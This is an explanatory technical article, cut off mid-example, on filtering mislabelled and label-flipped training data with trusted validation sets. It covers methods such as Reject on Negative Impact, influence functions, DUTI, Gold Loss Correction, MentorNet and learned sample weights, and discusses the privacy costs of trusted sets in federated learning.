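# Filtering mislabelled training data with a trusted validation set, and what that set costs in privacy when training is distributed

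## Wrong labels, trusted examples and training on distributed data

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns from labelled examples, and in large collections some of the labels are usually wrong. One family of defences uses a trusted set, a small collection of examples whose labels someone has checked. During training, an algorithm measures how well the model does on the trusted set and uses the result to set how much each of the other examples counts. Researchers developed the idea for centralised training, where one organisation holds all the data. In federated learning, owners such as hospitals, companies and phone users keep their own data, and a server combines the changes that each owner makes to a shared model. A trusted set still has to be drawn from someone's data, and checking the labels still requires someone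 to look at the examples.

### Label noise and label flips

Let $y_i$ be the label that a dataset records for example $i$, and $y_i^*$ the example's true class. A label flip replaces the correct class with another, so that $y_i \neq y_i^*$, and leaves the input unchanged. Accidental flips make up random label noise. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Cordeiro and Carneiro, 2020) attributes this noise to inputs too poor to label, mistakes by experts, disagreement between experts, and data entry errors such as a wrong click. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) cites studies from 2015 to 2019 whose estimates of the share of wrong labels in real datasets range from 8.0% to 38.5%.

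A label-flipping attack produces the same kind of error on purpose. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classes it as a form of poisoning in which the attacker changes the labels of selected samples but leaves their inputs unchanged. Unlike an annotator who makes mistakes, an attacker can search for the flips that do the most damage, and one method in the survey does this by optimisation.

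Experiments imitate these errors by corrupting a clean dataset, usually in one of three patterns. The most common is the uniform flip, in which a label changes with probability $\eta$ to one of the other $C-1$ classes, each equally likely. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) also tested flips from every class to a single background class, which imitate annotators who overlook an object and label it as background. The third pattern changes labels from one source class to one target class, often a similar one. Cordeiro and Carneiro give the examples of trucks labelled as automobiles in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and handwritten 2s labelled as 7s. An attacker who wants the finished model to make one particular mistake would also choose this pattern.

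Wrong labels are much harder to filter in some patterns than in others. At a uniform rate of 40% with ten classes, 60% of the truck pictures keep the right label and each wrong class gets about 4.4%, so the right label easily wins a vote among similar pictures. If the whole 40% goes to "automobile", the right label wins only 60 to 40, and it loses once the rate passes 50%. Success against uniform flips is therefore weak evidence that a method would work against an attacker. Cordeiro and Carneiro consider uniform noise unlikely in real data, although it is the main baseline in experiments. The stated rate can also be higher than the share of wrong labels, because some experiments draw the replacement label from all classes, including the true one. In ten-class data, 40% corruption then gives only 36% wrong labels.

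### How a network memorises wrong labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained ordinary image networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing every training label with a random one. A version of the Inception network with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the 50,000 training images. It scored 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing gives with ten classes, compared with 85.75% when trained on the true labels.

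Capacity explains how this can happen. Zhang and colleagues construct a two-layer network with $2n+d$ parameters that can reproduce any labelling of $n$ examples with $d$ input values each. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is 103,072 parameters, a fraction of the number in the experiment's networks. A network can reach zero training loss by learning either a rule that holds for all trucks or a long list of exceptions, and the loss alone does not distinguish between them.

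Wrong labels do their harm late in training. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share and fit the noise afterwards. Once the network classifies the correctly labelled images well, their loss is close to zero, so most of the remaining gradient comes from the mislabelled images. To fit a truck labelled "ship", the network has to bend the class boundary around that image, and it may then misclassify new trucks that resemble it. In Ketha and Ramaswamy's experiments, accuracy on correctly labelled test images peaks early and then falls while the network keeps fitting the corrupted labels.

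Wrong labels can greatly reduce accuracy. Ren and colleagues report that 40% uniform label flips lowered a large network's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 95.5% to 67.97%, and that 40% background flips lowered a smaller network's accuracy from 92.5% to 59.54%.

Memorisation does not always do this damage. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models learned sums such as 3012+2473 from data with some wrong answers. They first gave correct answers even on the corrupted items, then memorised the wrong ones, but still ended with near-perfect accuracy on new sums. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), by contrast, reports that on arithmetic tasks the model fitted the wrong labels faster than the right ones. Networks also memorise correctly labelled data. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Becker, Konrad and colleagues gave each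 image in ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, a random tag and attached a second output to a network to predict the tags. The network predicted about 70% of them correctly. Penalising it for this ability raised test accuracy by 1.5 points on ImageNet but lowered it on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes.

So memorisation and harm don't always occur together, at least on arithmetic. They mostly do in image classification, where defences against flipped labels are usually tested, but the order in which a network fits its examples still seems too unreliable to be the only sign of a wrong label.

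### Two senses of regularisation

Regularisation is the usual remedy for a model that fits its training data too closely, and the word has a wide meaning. *Regularization for Deep Learning* (2017) applies it to any supplementary technique that aims at better results on the test set. Opperman, Bosman and Malan (2026), in *Regularisation in neural networks*, include changes to the data, the architecture and the training procedure as well as extra terms in the loss. Two of these meanings matter for wrong labels, and a single formula from Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *MentorNet*, contains both. Up to scaling, and with the symbols renamed, it is

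$$\min_{\theta,\; w \in [0,1]^N} \;\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \ell_i(\theta) \;+\; G(w) \;+\; \gamma \lVert \theta \rVert^2 .$$

$\theta$ is the model's parameters and $\ell_i(\theta)$ is its loss on example $i$. The last term is the usual regularisation penalty, which grows with the size of the parameters (also called weight decay). The sample weights $w_i$ also regularise, by limiting which examples the model may fit. The term $G$ keeps the $w_i$ from all dropping to zero, which would otherwise minimise the objective.

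Setting $G(w) = -\tau \sum_i w_i$ turns the weighting into a filter. Example $i$ then contributes $w_i(\ell_i - \tau)$ to the total, which is lowest at $w_i = 1$ if the example's loss is below the threshold $\tau$ and at $w_i = 0$ if its loss is above $\tau$, so examples with losses above the threshold drop out of training. Jiang and colleagues also use a softer version, in which the weight declines linearly from one to zero as the loss grows. Excluding an example is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so "regularisation-based" defences include methods that discard samples.

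The usual regularisation penalty is poorly targeted against flipped labels because it restrains the whole model, including its ability to learn true patterns. Zhang and colleagues found that Inception still fitted about 90% of random ImageNet labels with explicit regularisers switched on. Regularisation can still help, however. An older network, AlexNet, failed to fit random labels once they added weight decay, and Arpit and colleagues could hinder the fitting of noise with well-tuned dropout, which switches off random units during training, without hurting performance on real data.

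Weighting training examples can improve accuracy even when the weights contain no information about which labels are wrong. As a control, Ren and colleagues assigned weights at random, and CIFAR-10 accuracy under 40% uniform flips rose from 67.97% to 86.06%. Under background flips, where the wrong labels all belong to one class, random weights raised accuracy by ten points on CIFAR-10 but not at all on CIFAR-100. For errors of this kind, the weights have to depend on which labels are wrong.

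### The trusted set and the bilevel problem

Training loss is a poor guide to which labels are wrong. A mislabelled picture of a truck has a high loss, but so does a correctly labelled picture of a rare kind of truck. Ren and colleagues point out that methods against label noise give priority to examples with a low loss, while methods against class imbalance give priority to those with a high one, so neither rule works on a dataset with both problems. They conclude that the task is not properly defined without some unbiased examples to measure success on. The trusted set, also called a clean validation set, a root dataset or a benchmark dataset, supplies these examples. It can be small. Of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, Ren and colleagues used 1,000 with clean labels as the trusted set in their uniform-flip tests, and ten per class in their background-flip tests.

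The trusted set enters training through a bilevel problem, an optimisation with another optimisation inside it. Let $\lambda$ be the outer variables, the settings that the defence may choose, and let $(\tilde x_j, \tilde y_j)$, for $j = 1, \dots, M$, be the trusted examples. The problem is

$$\min_{\lambda} \;\; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(\theta^*(\lambda);\, \tilde x_j, \tilde y_j\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(\lambda) \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, L_{\text{train}}(\theta, \lambda).$$

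The chosen settings are those that give the model the lowest loss on the trusted set after it has trained with them on the untrusted data. *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (2018) illustrates this with a single outer variable, the strength $\gamma$ of a parameter penalty. For label filtering, the outer variables are the $N$ sample weights $w_i$, and the training loss is $L_{\text{train}} = \sum_i w_i \ell_i(\theta)$.

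A toy case shows how sample weights and a penalty differ. Let the model be one number $\theta$ that should equal 10. The training data contain two readings, 10 and a wrong one, 2, and the trusted set contains one reading of 10. With sample weights, the inner problem minimises $w_1(\theta-10)^2 + w_2(\theta-2)^2$, and its solution is the weighted average of the readings. The outer problem sets $w_2 = 0$, giving $\theta = 10$. With a penalty, the inner problem minimises $(\theta-10)^2 + (\theta-2)^2 + \gamma\theta^2$, and its solution is $\theta = 12/(2+\gamma)$. This never exceeds 6, so the best choice is no penalty, which leaves $\theta$ at 6. If instead 2 is right and 10 is wrong, $\gamma = 4$ gives exactly the right answer. The penalty pulls $\theta$ towards zero, so it helps here only when the wrong reading is larger than the right one.

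If a large network can fit every label perfectly, any set of strictly positive weights leaves the same perfect solutions available, and halving the weight of a mislabelled example may only delay its memorisation. The weights make a difference when they reach zero, when training stops early, or when a parameter penalty forces a trade-off between fitting different examples. In theory, *Far-HO* (2018) chooses, among tied inner solutions, the one with the lowest validation error, but ordinary training on the untrusted data has no way to find it.

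Data hyper-cleaning is the version with one weight per training example, and researchers still use it to test optimisation algorithms. *A Single-Loop, Constant-Batch First-Order Penalty Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses training sets with up to 99% wrong labels. *Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) uses 8,000 training examples, about half of them with wrong labels, and 2,000 clean ones. Its 8,000 weights depend on only 2,000 trusted examples, so they can easily fit chance features of the trusted set. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists such overfitting as a limitation of the bilevel approach, and adds that the inner training rarely reaches an exact solution.

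### One round of federated learning

Filtering with a trusted set assumes that one party can see both the training data and the trusted set, but often no party can. *Robust and Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning* (2021) describes a hospital with too few lung cancer patients to train an accurate detector. Several hospitals together would have enough, but each has to keep its CT scans private to protect its patients. Federated learning lets them train a joint model without sharing the scans.

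1. The server sends the current parameters $\theta_t$ to the clients that take part in the round.
2. Client $k$ trains the model for a few steps on its own $n_k$ examples and arrives at new parameters $\theta_t^k$.
3. The client sends the difference $\Delta_k = \theta_t^k - \theta_t$, its client update, to the server. The examples and their labels stay where they are.
4. The server averages the updates, usually in proportion to the number of examples behind each, and sets $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} \Delta_k$, where $n$ is the total number of examples in the round.

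Wrong labels enter at step 2, where the server can't inspect them. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) consider it realistic to assume that a malicious client controls its inputs, its labels and the update it sends. Client data are also typically non-IID, meaning that their distributions differ between clients. An odd update may come from flipped labels or from a hospital with unusual patients, and it may not be possible to tell which from the update alone.

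Updates also leak information about the examples used to compute them, and secure aggregation is a common defence. This cryptographic protocol shows the server only the sum of the updates. In the usual construction, each pair of clients agrees on a random vector, or mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. A single masked update looks like random numbers to the server, but the masks cancel in the sum. Practical versions also let the remaining clients remove the masks of those that drop out partway through. Because the protocol hides malicious updates as well as honest ones, the server can no longer screen incoming updates for corruption, as Goldblum and colleagues note.

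The defence conflicts with the training scheme because somebody has to inspect the trusted examples and confirm their labels, while federated learning exists so that nobody has to hand examples over. How much privacy clients lose depends on who holds the trusted set and what the parties learn about one another's data when they use it. If the server collects the set from clients, some of them give up the kind of record that federated learning was meant to protect. Clients can instead keep their own trusted sets, so that no example leaves its owner. In the experiments of *FAB* (2026), a method for distributed bilevel problems, each participant sets aside a tenth of its data for validation, and only the training part contains label noise. Outside an experiment, each client would have to check its own validation labels, and a client that flips labels on purpose could flip those as well.

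## 2008 to 2018: checking training points against trusted data outside the training loop

In the earliest uses of trusted data, the defender tested the training examples, or worked out a correction once, before training the model in the ordinary way.

### Rejecting examples that do harm

Spam filters are an obvious place to test training data, because spammers write much of it. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Their dictionary attack used emails full of ordinary words. A filter trained on these emails as spam learns that ordinary words indicate spam. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

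Their defence, Reject on Negative Impact, tests every new email before the filter trains on it.

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages from the initial pool of emails, which the defender has to assume is sound.
2. Train the filter on the 20 messages, then on the same 20 plus the candidate email, and compare the errors on the validation messages.
3. Do this for five independent draws and average the change.
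4. Reject the candidate if it makes the filter significantly worse.

The test used 120 ordinary spam messages and 15 repetitions of each of seven dictionary attacks. Averaged over the draws, every attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any threshold between these two values flags every attack email and no ordinary spam.

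The tiny training sets help because one email among 21 can shift the filter noticeably, while its effect among 10,000 would probably be too small to measure. But with five draws, each candidate requires at least five retrainings, so an inbox of 10,000 messages requires at least 50,000. This is practical for SpamBayes because its training amounts to counting words.

The attack emails really were spam, so their labels were correct. The same procedure can be applied to flipped labels, but it tests each candidate alone, and a hundred flips that do serious damage together may each look harmless. The procedure also failed against a focused attack, in which the attacker fills spam with words from a specific email the victim is about to receive, such as a bid from the attacker's competitor. The validation set didn't contain that future email, so testing on it didn't show the damage. Similarly, a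 trusted set with no examples of fire engines can't be used to detect that fire engines have been relabelled in the training data.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, replaced the retraining with a formula from robust statistics. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average training loss over $n$ examples, and let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of that loss at $\hat\theta$. If training example $z$ gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$, the minimum moves by about $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z,\hat\theta)$. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the loss on another example $z'$ gives the influence of $z$ on $z'$:

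$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = -\nabla \ell(z', \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta).$$

Removing $z$ is the same as setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so it changes the loss on $z'$ by about $-\mathcal{I}(z,z')/n$. To check training data against a trusted set, one replaces $\nabla \ell(z', \hat\theta)$ with the gradient of the validation loss. If an example's influence is positive, removing it should lower the validation loss.

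The approximation holds only for small changes. In the earlier toy case, the training readings are 10 and a wrong 2, and the fitted $\theta$ is 6. The wrong reading has a gradient of 8 and $H$ is 2, so the formula predicts that removing it moves $\theta$ by $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{8}{2} = 2$, to 8. Retraining without it gives 10. The formula is wrong here because removing one of two readings is a large change. With thousands of examples, the error is usually much smaller. For a simple digit classifier with 55,000 training images, Koh and Liang found that the formula's predictions closely matched actual retraining.

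Computing $H$ directly is infeasible for a large model. For the Inception network that memorised random labels, $H$ would have 2.7 trillion entries. Koh and Liang approximate the product of $H^{-1}$ and the gradient on $z'$ without forming the matrix. They compute this product once for each $z'$, and then need only a gradient and a dot product for each training example.

Their experiment with mislabelled data took its trusted information from a simulated inspector, who checked emails one at a time, rather than from a trusted set. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 training emails and ranked each email by its influence on itself, $\mathcal{I}(z,z)$, which approximates how badly the model would do on that email if it hadn't trained on it. The inspector worked down the list and corrected the flipped labels. This repaired the dataset with fewer inspections than checking emails at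 random or in order of training loss.

### Finding the smallest set of label changes

Influence treats the training examples one by one, which is a weakness when many wrong labels agree with one another. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, instead look for the smallest set of label changes that makes the trained model agree with the trusted examples. Their method, DUTI, gives each training example $i$ a soft label $\delta_i$, a set of probabilities over the classes, and solves

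$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} c_j\, \ell(\theta(\delta); \tilde x_j, \tilde y_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k} \delta_{ik}\, \ell(\theta(\delta); x_i, k) + \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (1-\delta_{i,y_i}).$$

Here $\theta(\delta)$ is the model trained on the soft labels, so this is a bilevel problem whose outer variables are the labels. The first term is the model's loss on the trusted examples, each weighted by a confidence $c_j$. The second is its loss on the soft labels, and the third penalizes moving probability away from the recorded label $y_i$. DUTI starts with a $\gamma$ just small enough to allow some change and keeps halving it, collecting the examples whose most probable label has changed, until the list exceeds the number an expert is willing to check.

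The second term matters most when the errors are systematic. In one test, 24 of 100 points on a sine curve had the wrong sign. All 24 were on the same peak, and three trusted points lay near one side of it. DUTI flagged wrong points across the whole peak, while influence functions and a nearest-neighbour rule flagged only those near the trusted points and missed half of the wrong points.

On real data, DUTI did better than the other methods on precision (the share of flagged labels that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong labels that get flagged). The tests used loan applications (340 training examples, 96 wrong labels, 40 trusted examples) and income records (1,000 training examples, 218 wrong labels, 40 trusted examples). A label counted as "wrong" if it disagreed with a classifier trained on a favoured group, older applicants for the loans and men for the incomes, so the trusted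 labels were themselves a model's output. A test on handwritten digits gives cleaner evidence. A network reading blurred images had mislabelled 133 of 400 training examples, and with 160 trusted digits DUTI proposed the right correction for more than half of the mislabelled examples in under 200 attempts.

A training label can conflict with the trusted set and still be correct. Zhang, Zhu and Wright show that this can happen when the model is too simple for the data, or when the trusted examples come from a region with little training data. DUTI then flags correct labels.

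### Correcting the loss instead of the data

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, don't try to identify wrong labels at all. Their Gold Loss Correction estimates how often each class turns into each other class and builds those rates into the loss. First they train a network on the untrusted data, so that it predicts the recorded label, errors included. Then they run it on the trusted examples. If $A_i$ is the set of trusted inputs whose true class is $i$, the estimated probability that class $i$ receives label $j$ is

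$$\hat C_{ij} = \frac{1}{|A_i|} \sum_{x \in A_i} \hat p(\tilde y = j \mid x),$$

where $\tilde y$ is the recorded, possibly wrong label. Finally they train a new network $g$, with the ordinary loss on trusted examples and the loss of $\hat C^\top g(x)$ on untrusted ones.

Suppose there are only trucks and automobiles. On three trusted trucks, the first network gives the label "automobile" probabilities of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, which average 0.40. On the trusted automobiles, it gives "truck" an average of 0.10. The estimate is

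$$\hat C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the new network $g$ gives a picture a 95% probability of being a truck, the correction turns this into a 42.5% probability that the recorded label is "automobile" ($0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.05$). When that label appears, the loss is 0.86 instead of 3.00, so the label does little to change the network's prediction. Over many trucks, the corrected loss is lowest when $g$ gives "truck" a probability of 100%, because the corrected predictions match the 60–40 split in the labels only at that value. Without the correction, the loss would be lowest when $g$ gave "truck" a probability of 60%.

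The same reasoning works even if 70% of trucks are mislabelled, although any vote among similar pictures fails at that rate. It stops working when the rows of $\hat C$ are equal, because the recorded label then contains no information about the true class.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks at eleven levels of corruption, from 0 to 100%. The table gives the area under the curve of test error against corruption level, which is roughly the average error in percent. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers. The third column of errors is for an older correction that estimates the matrix without trusted examples.

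| Dataset, trusted share | Flips | No correction | Trusted set only | Correction without trusted set | Gold Loss Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5% | uniform | 31.9 | 39.6 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | to one class | 53.3 | 39.6 | 38.6 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 5% | uniform | 48.8 | 82.4 | 47.7 | 42.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 5% | to one class | 62.1 | 82.4 | 61.6 | 27.1 |
| SVHN, 1% | uniform | 25.5 | 79.7 | 24.2 | 28.1 |
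| SVHN, 1% | to one class | 51.0 | 79.7 | 43.9 | 21.7 |

The trusted examples made almost no difference against uniform label flips on CIFAR-10, and on SVHN the correction did slightly worse than no correction. They made a very large difference against flips to a single class, which an attacker is more likely to use. Gold Loss Correction also beat the learned sample weights of Ren and colleagues in these tests, although corruption near 100% favours it because a weighting scheme has hardly any correct labels left to keep, while the correction matrix can map consistently wrong labels back to the right ones.

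The correction helped less when the label errors were more natural. When a weak classifier supplied the CIFAR-10 labels and got only 40% of them right, correction with 1% trusted data lowered the error from 28.3% to 26.9%. Using a single matrix also relies on the main assumption that every truck image has the same label-flip rates, which fails if an attacker relabels only one kind of truck. Training on the trusted examples without correction partly offsets this.

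### Relabelling by the neighbours

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, proposed a method that appears to need no trusted data. It finds each training example's $k$ nearest neighbours and gives the example their most common label if that label's share is at least $\eta$. The method relies on the attacker flipping the labels of examples far from the class boundary, where flipped labels do the most harm and stand out most from their neighbours.

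Their attack is nearly the reverse of Reject on Negative Impact. At each step it tries flipping each remaining label, retrains every time, and keeps the flip that raises the validation loss most, so flipping 20 labels out of 100 takes 1,810 retrainings. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied a linear classifier's error by 2.8 on breast cancer records, 6.0 on handwritten 1s and 7s, and 4.5 on spam. Relabelling returned the error to about its clean level on the breast cancer and spam data, and left it very slightly higher than that on the digits. Without an attack, relabelling reduced accuracy a little.

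The relabelling step uses only the untrusted data, but Paudice and colleagues chose $k$ by accuracy on 100 clean validation examples that the attacker could not tamper with. The untrusted training set also had 100 examples. Fixing $k$ in advance would remove the need for trusted data, but the chosen value might be a poor one, because larger values worked better under heavy poisoning and smaller values under light poisoning.

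### Removing suspected examples in 2025 and 2026

Removing suspected examples and retraining is still common, but most current detectors no longer test each example's effect on trusted data. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compare scores from ordinary training, such as how much more strongly the network predicted another class than the recorded one, averaged across training. That score was among the best in most settings, but no method was best in all of them. They tuned the classifiers on validation data that included wrong labels, because clean validation data would require manual labelling.

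Removing suspected mislabelled examples can work very well without trusted labels. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), removal raised test accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.6 points on average, while removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by less than two points. Average accuracy after removal was 90.2%, compared with 85.8% for removing high-loss examples and 90.3% for confident learning, an established method that estimates a table of label errors from the model's own predictions. In *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026), fine-tuning on cleaned data cut test error by 33.8%.

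The gains from filtering depend on how many labels are wrong and what other data is removed with them. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) reports no benefit from any form of removal. The apps that seemed most likely to be mislabelled made up less than 1% of the total, and removing a larger group of suspected apps also discarded useful information. The test set contained the same kinds of error as the training set, so the evaluation could have missed a real improvement. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that filtering can remove a minority class or group from the data entirely.

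People still need to check suspected labelling errors in medical images. *Reliable Mislabel Detection for Video Capsule Endoscopy Data* (2026) reports that cleaning a dataset of images from swallowed capsule cameras raised accuracy from 90.99% to 93.83%, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 53.70% to 71.58%. Three clinicians then reviewed the 100 most suspicious images and confirmed that 29 of them had been labelled abnormal but showed normal tissue.

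### Why per-point checks were too slow for deep networks

Testing each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images by leaving it out and retraining would require 50,000 networks for a single pass, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues trained just over 500 for all their CIFAR experiments. The results would also change as soon as the defender removed some of the images. Tiny training sets kept the computation manageable for SpamBayes, but a deep network learns almost nothing from 20 images. DUTI also requires repeated retraining, at every step of its search, and its paper puts the limit at training sets in the thousands.

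Influence functions avoid the retraining, but the theory behind them assumes a loss with a single minimum, which deep networks don't have. Koh and Liang tested them on a network that violated this assumption and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes, but the network had only 2,616 parameters. The scores are also computed after training, when a large network may already have memorised the wrong labels. The loss on a memorised example is close to zero, and so is the gradient used in the formula. Learning sample weights avoids this delay by using the validation gradient during training.

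## 2017 to 2025: learning sample weights during training

A neural network learns from small random groups of examples, called batches, and updates its parameters once per batch. From 2017, researchers set sample weights batch by batch, so that they could reduce a wrong label's influence before the network memorised it. Some methods compute an example's weight from its loss, and others from the direction in which it would change the parameters.

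### MentorNet: weights from the loss

Jiang and colleagues first titled their paper *MentorNet: Regularizing Very Deep Neural Networks on Corrupted Labels*. The 2018 version replaces "regularizing" with "learning data-driven curriculum", where a curriculum is a plan for how much each example counts at each stage of training. The objective is the earlier one with sample weights and a parameter penalty, now with a specific choice of the term $G$:

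$$G(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_2 w_i^2 - (\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)\, w_i \Big).$$

With the model held fixed, setting the derivative of the objective with respect to $w_i$ to zero gives

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \lambda_1}{\lambda_2},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. If $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 2$, examples with losses of 0.5, 2 and 4 get weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. Jiang and colleagues show that training with these weights amounts to training with a loss that levels off. In this case no example can contribute more than 2, however large its ordinary loss, so an example with a very high loss stops affecting the parameters.

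The formula needs no trusted labels, but someone has to choose its two thresholds, and fixed thresholds don't adjust to how training is going. MentorNet, a small second network, learns the weighting from data instead. Jiang and colleagues train it together with the main network, which they call StudentNet.

1. For the first fifth of training, MentorNet drops examples at random while StudentNet learns the simple, common patterns.
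2. The defender takes a few thousand training examples whose true labels are known and marks each with 1 if its recorded label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. MentorNet learns to predict the mark from the example's current loss, the gap between that loss and a moving average, the recorded label, and how far training has progressed.
3. In every later batch, MentorNet's output, a number between 0 and 1, is the sample weight. Jiang and colleagues update MentorNet twice during training, after changes in StudentNet's learning rate.

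MentorNet can also use an example's losses over several epochs (passes through the data), which would show whether how well the network's predictions match the label keeps changing. The tests with artificially corrupted labels used only the current epoch's loss and its difference from the moving average.

MentorNet needs an unusual trusted set, in which each example has both its correct label and the label that the unreliable process recorded. A hospital with carefully diagnosed scans couldn't use them to train MentorNet unless it also had the unreliable labels for the same scans.

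Jiang and colleagues used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images for this purpose. The table gives test accuracy in percent for a large StudentNet with 84 million parameters. "Loss threshold" is the all-or-nothing filter described earlier, from self-paced learning, an older method.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-100, 20% | CIFAR-100, 40% | CIFAR-100, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
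| Ordinary training | 82 | 69 | 18 | 60 | 45 | 8 |
| Loss threshold | 89 | 85 | 28 | 70 | 55 | 13 |
| Weight formula, no trusted labels | 91 | 77 | 33 | 72 | 56 | 14 |
| MentorNet with 5,000 trusted labels | 92 | 89 | 49 | 73 | 68 | 35 |

The trusted labels improved on the formula by only one point at 20% corruption, but they made a large difference at 80%. Some replacement labels happened to be correct, so 40% corruption on CIFAR-10 again means 36% wrong labels.

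The CIFAR-100 columns are more interesting for privacy because the MentorNet in those tests was trained on CIFAR-10 labels. A trusted set from one dataset therefore helped to filter another with different classes, and nobody had to check any CIFAR-100 labels. The transfer was easy, since both datasets contain small colour photographs and had the same uniform corruption. A MentorNet trained on uniform label flips may not detect the errors introduced by an attacker who relabels one class.

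MentorNet's gains were smaller elsewhere. With an Inception network of 1.7 million parameters, it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy at 40% corruption from 73% to 76%. On ImageNet with 40% corruption, it raised accuracy from 61.2% to 65.1%, while stronger dropout alone reached 62.8%. Jiang and colleagues also trained on WebVision, a set of 2.4 million images labelled by web search, and tested on clean ImageNet images. MentorNet reached 62.5%, compared with 59.0% for strong dropout, and 30,000 additional labels raised it to 64.2%.

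### Weights from one trial step

MentorNet still relies mainly on the loss, which is also high for rare but correctly labelled examples. Ren and colleagues instead compute each example's weight from the gradient, and their trusted set needs only correct labels. Solving the bilevel problem in full, with one weight per example, would mean training a network to the end for every setting of the weights, so they replace the full training run with a single step.

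Let $V(\theta)$ be the average loss on the trusted examples, or on a random batch of them. At parameters $\theta_t$, with a training batch of $n$ examples and a step size $\alpha$, the method works as follows.

**Perturb the weights.** Give each example in the batch a trial weight $\epsilon_i$. All the trial weights start at zero.

**Take a trial step.** Write the parameters after one weighted step as a function of the trial weights:

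$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \theta_t - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t).$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ the step leaves the parameters unchanged. The method uses the step to calculate how they would start to change if example $i$ gained a little weight. This change is $-\alpha \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t)$ per unit of weight.

**Differentiate the trusted-set loss.** By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial V(\hat\theta(\epsilon))}{\partial \epsilon_i}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = \nabla V(\theta_t)^\top \frac{\partial \hat\theta(\epsilon)}{\partial \epsilon_i}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -\alpha\, \nabla V(\theta_t)^\top \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t).$$

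One descent step from $\epsilon_i = 0$, with a step size $\kappa$, therefore sets the trial weight to

$$u_i = \kappa\alpha\, \nabla V(\theta_t)^\top \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t).$$

This is a positive constant times the inner product of the sample gradient and the validation gradient. It is positive if a step on example $i$ would also reduce the loss on the trusted set.

**Clip and normalise.** Replace negative values with zero and divide by the total:

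$$\tilde w_i = \max(u_i, 0), \qquad w_i = \frac{\tilde w_i}{\sum_j \tilde w_j}.$$

If every $\tilde w_i$ is zero, the whole batch gets zero weight. A negative weight would train the network to get an example wrong, which Ren and colleagues found usually makes training unstable. The constant $\kappa\alpha$ cancels in the division, so the defender has no extra step size to tune.

The algorithm then makes the actual update to the network, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \sum_i w_i \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t)$, draws a new batch and resets the trial weights to zero.

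The inner product resembles the influence formula of Koh and Liang, but it leaves out the Hessian and uses the network's parameters from partway through training.

### A worked example

As an example, a logistic regression model with two inputs and no bias term gives class 1 a probability of $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta^\top x})$, and the gradient of its loss on input $x$ with label $y$ is $(p - y)\,x$. At $\theta = (0,0)$, $p$ is 0.5 for every input. The trusted set is one point, $(1,1)$ with label 1, so the validation gradient is $(0.5 - 1)(1,1) = (-0.5, -0.5)$.

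| Sample | Recorded label | Gradient | Inner product | After clipping | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
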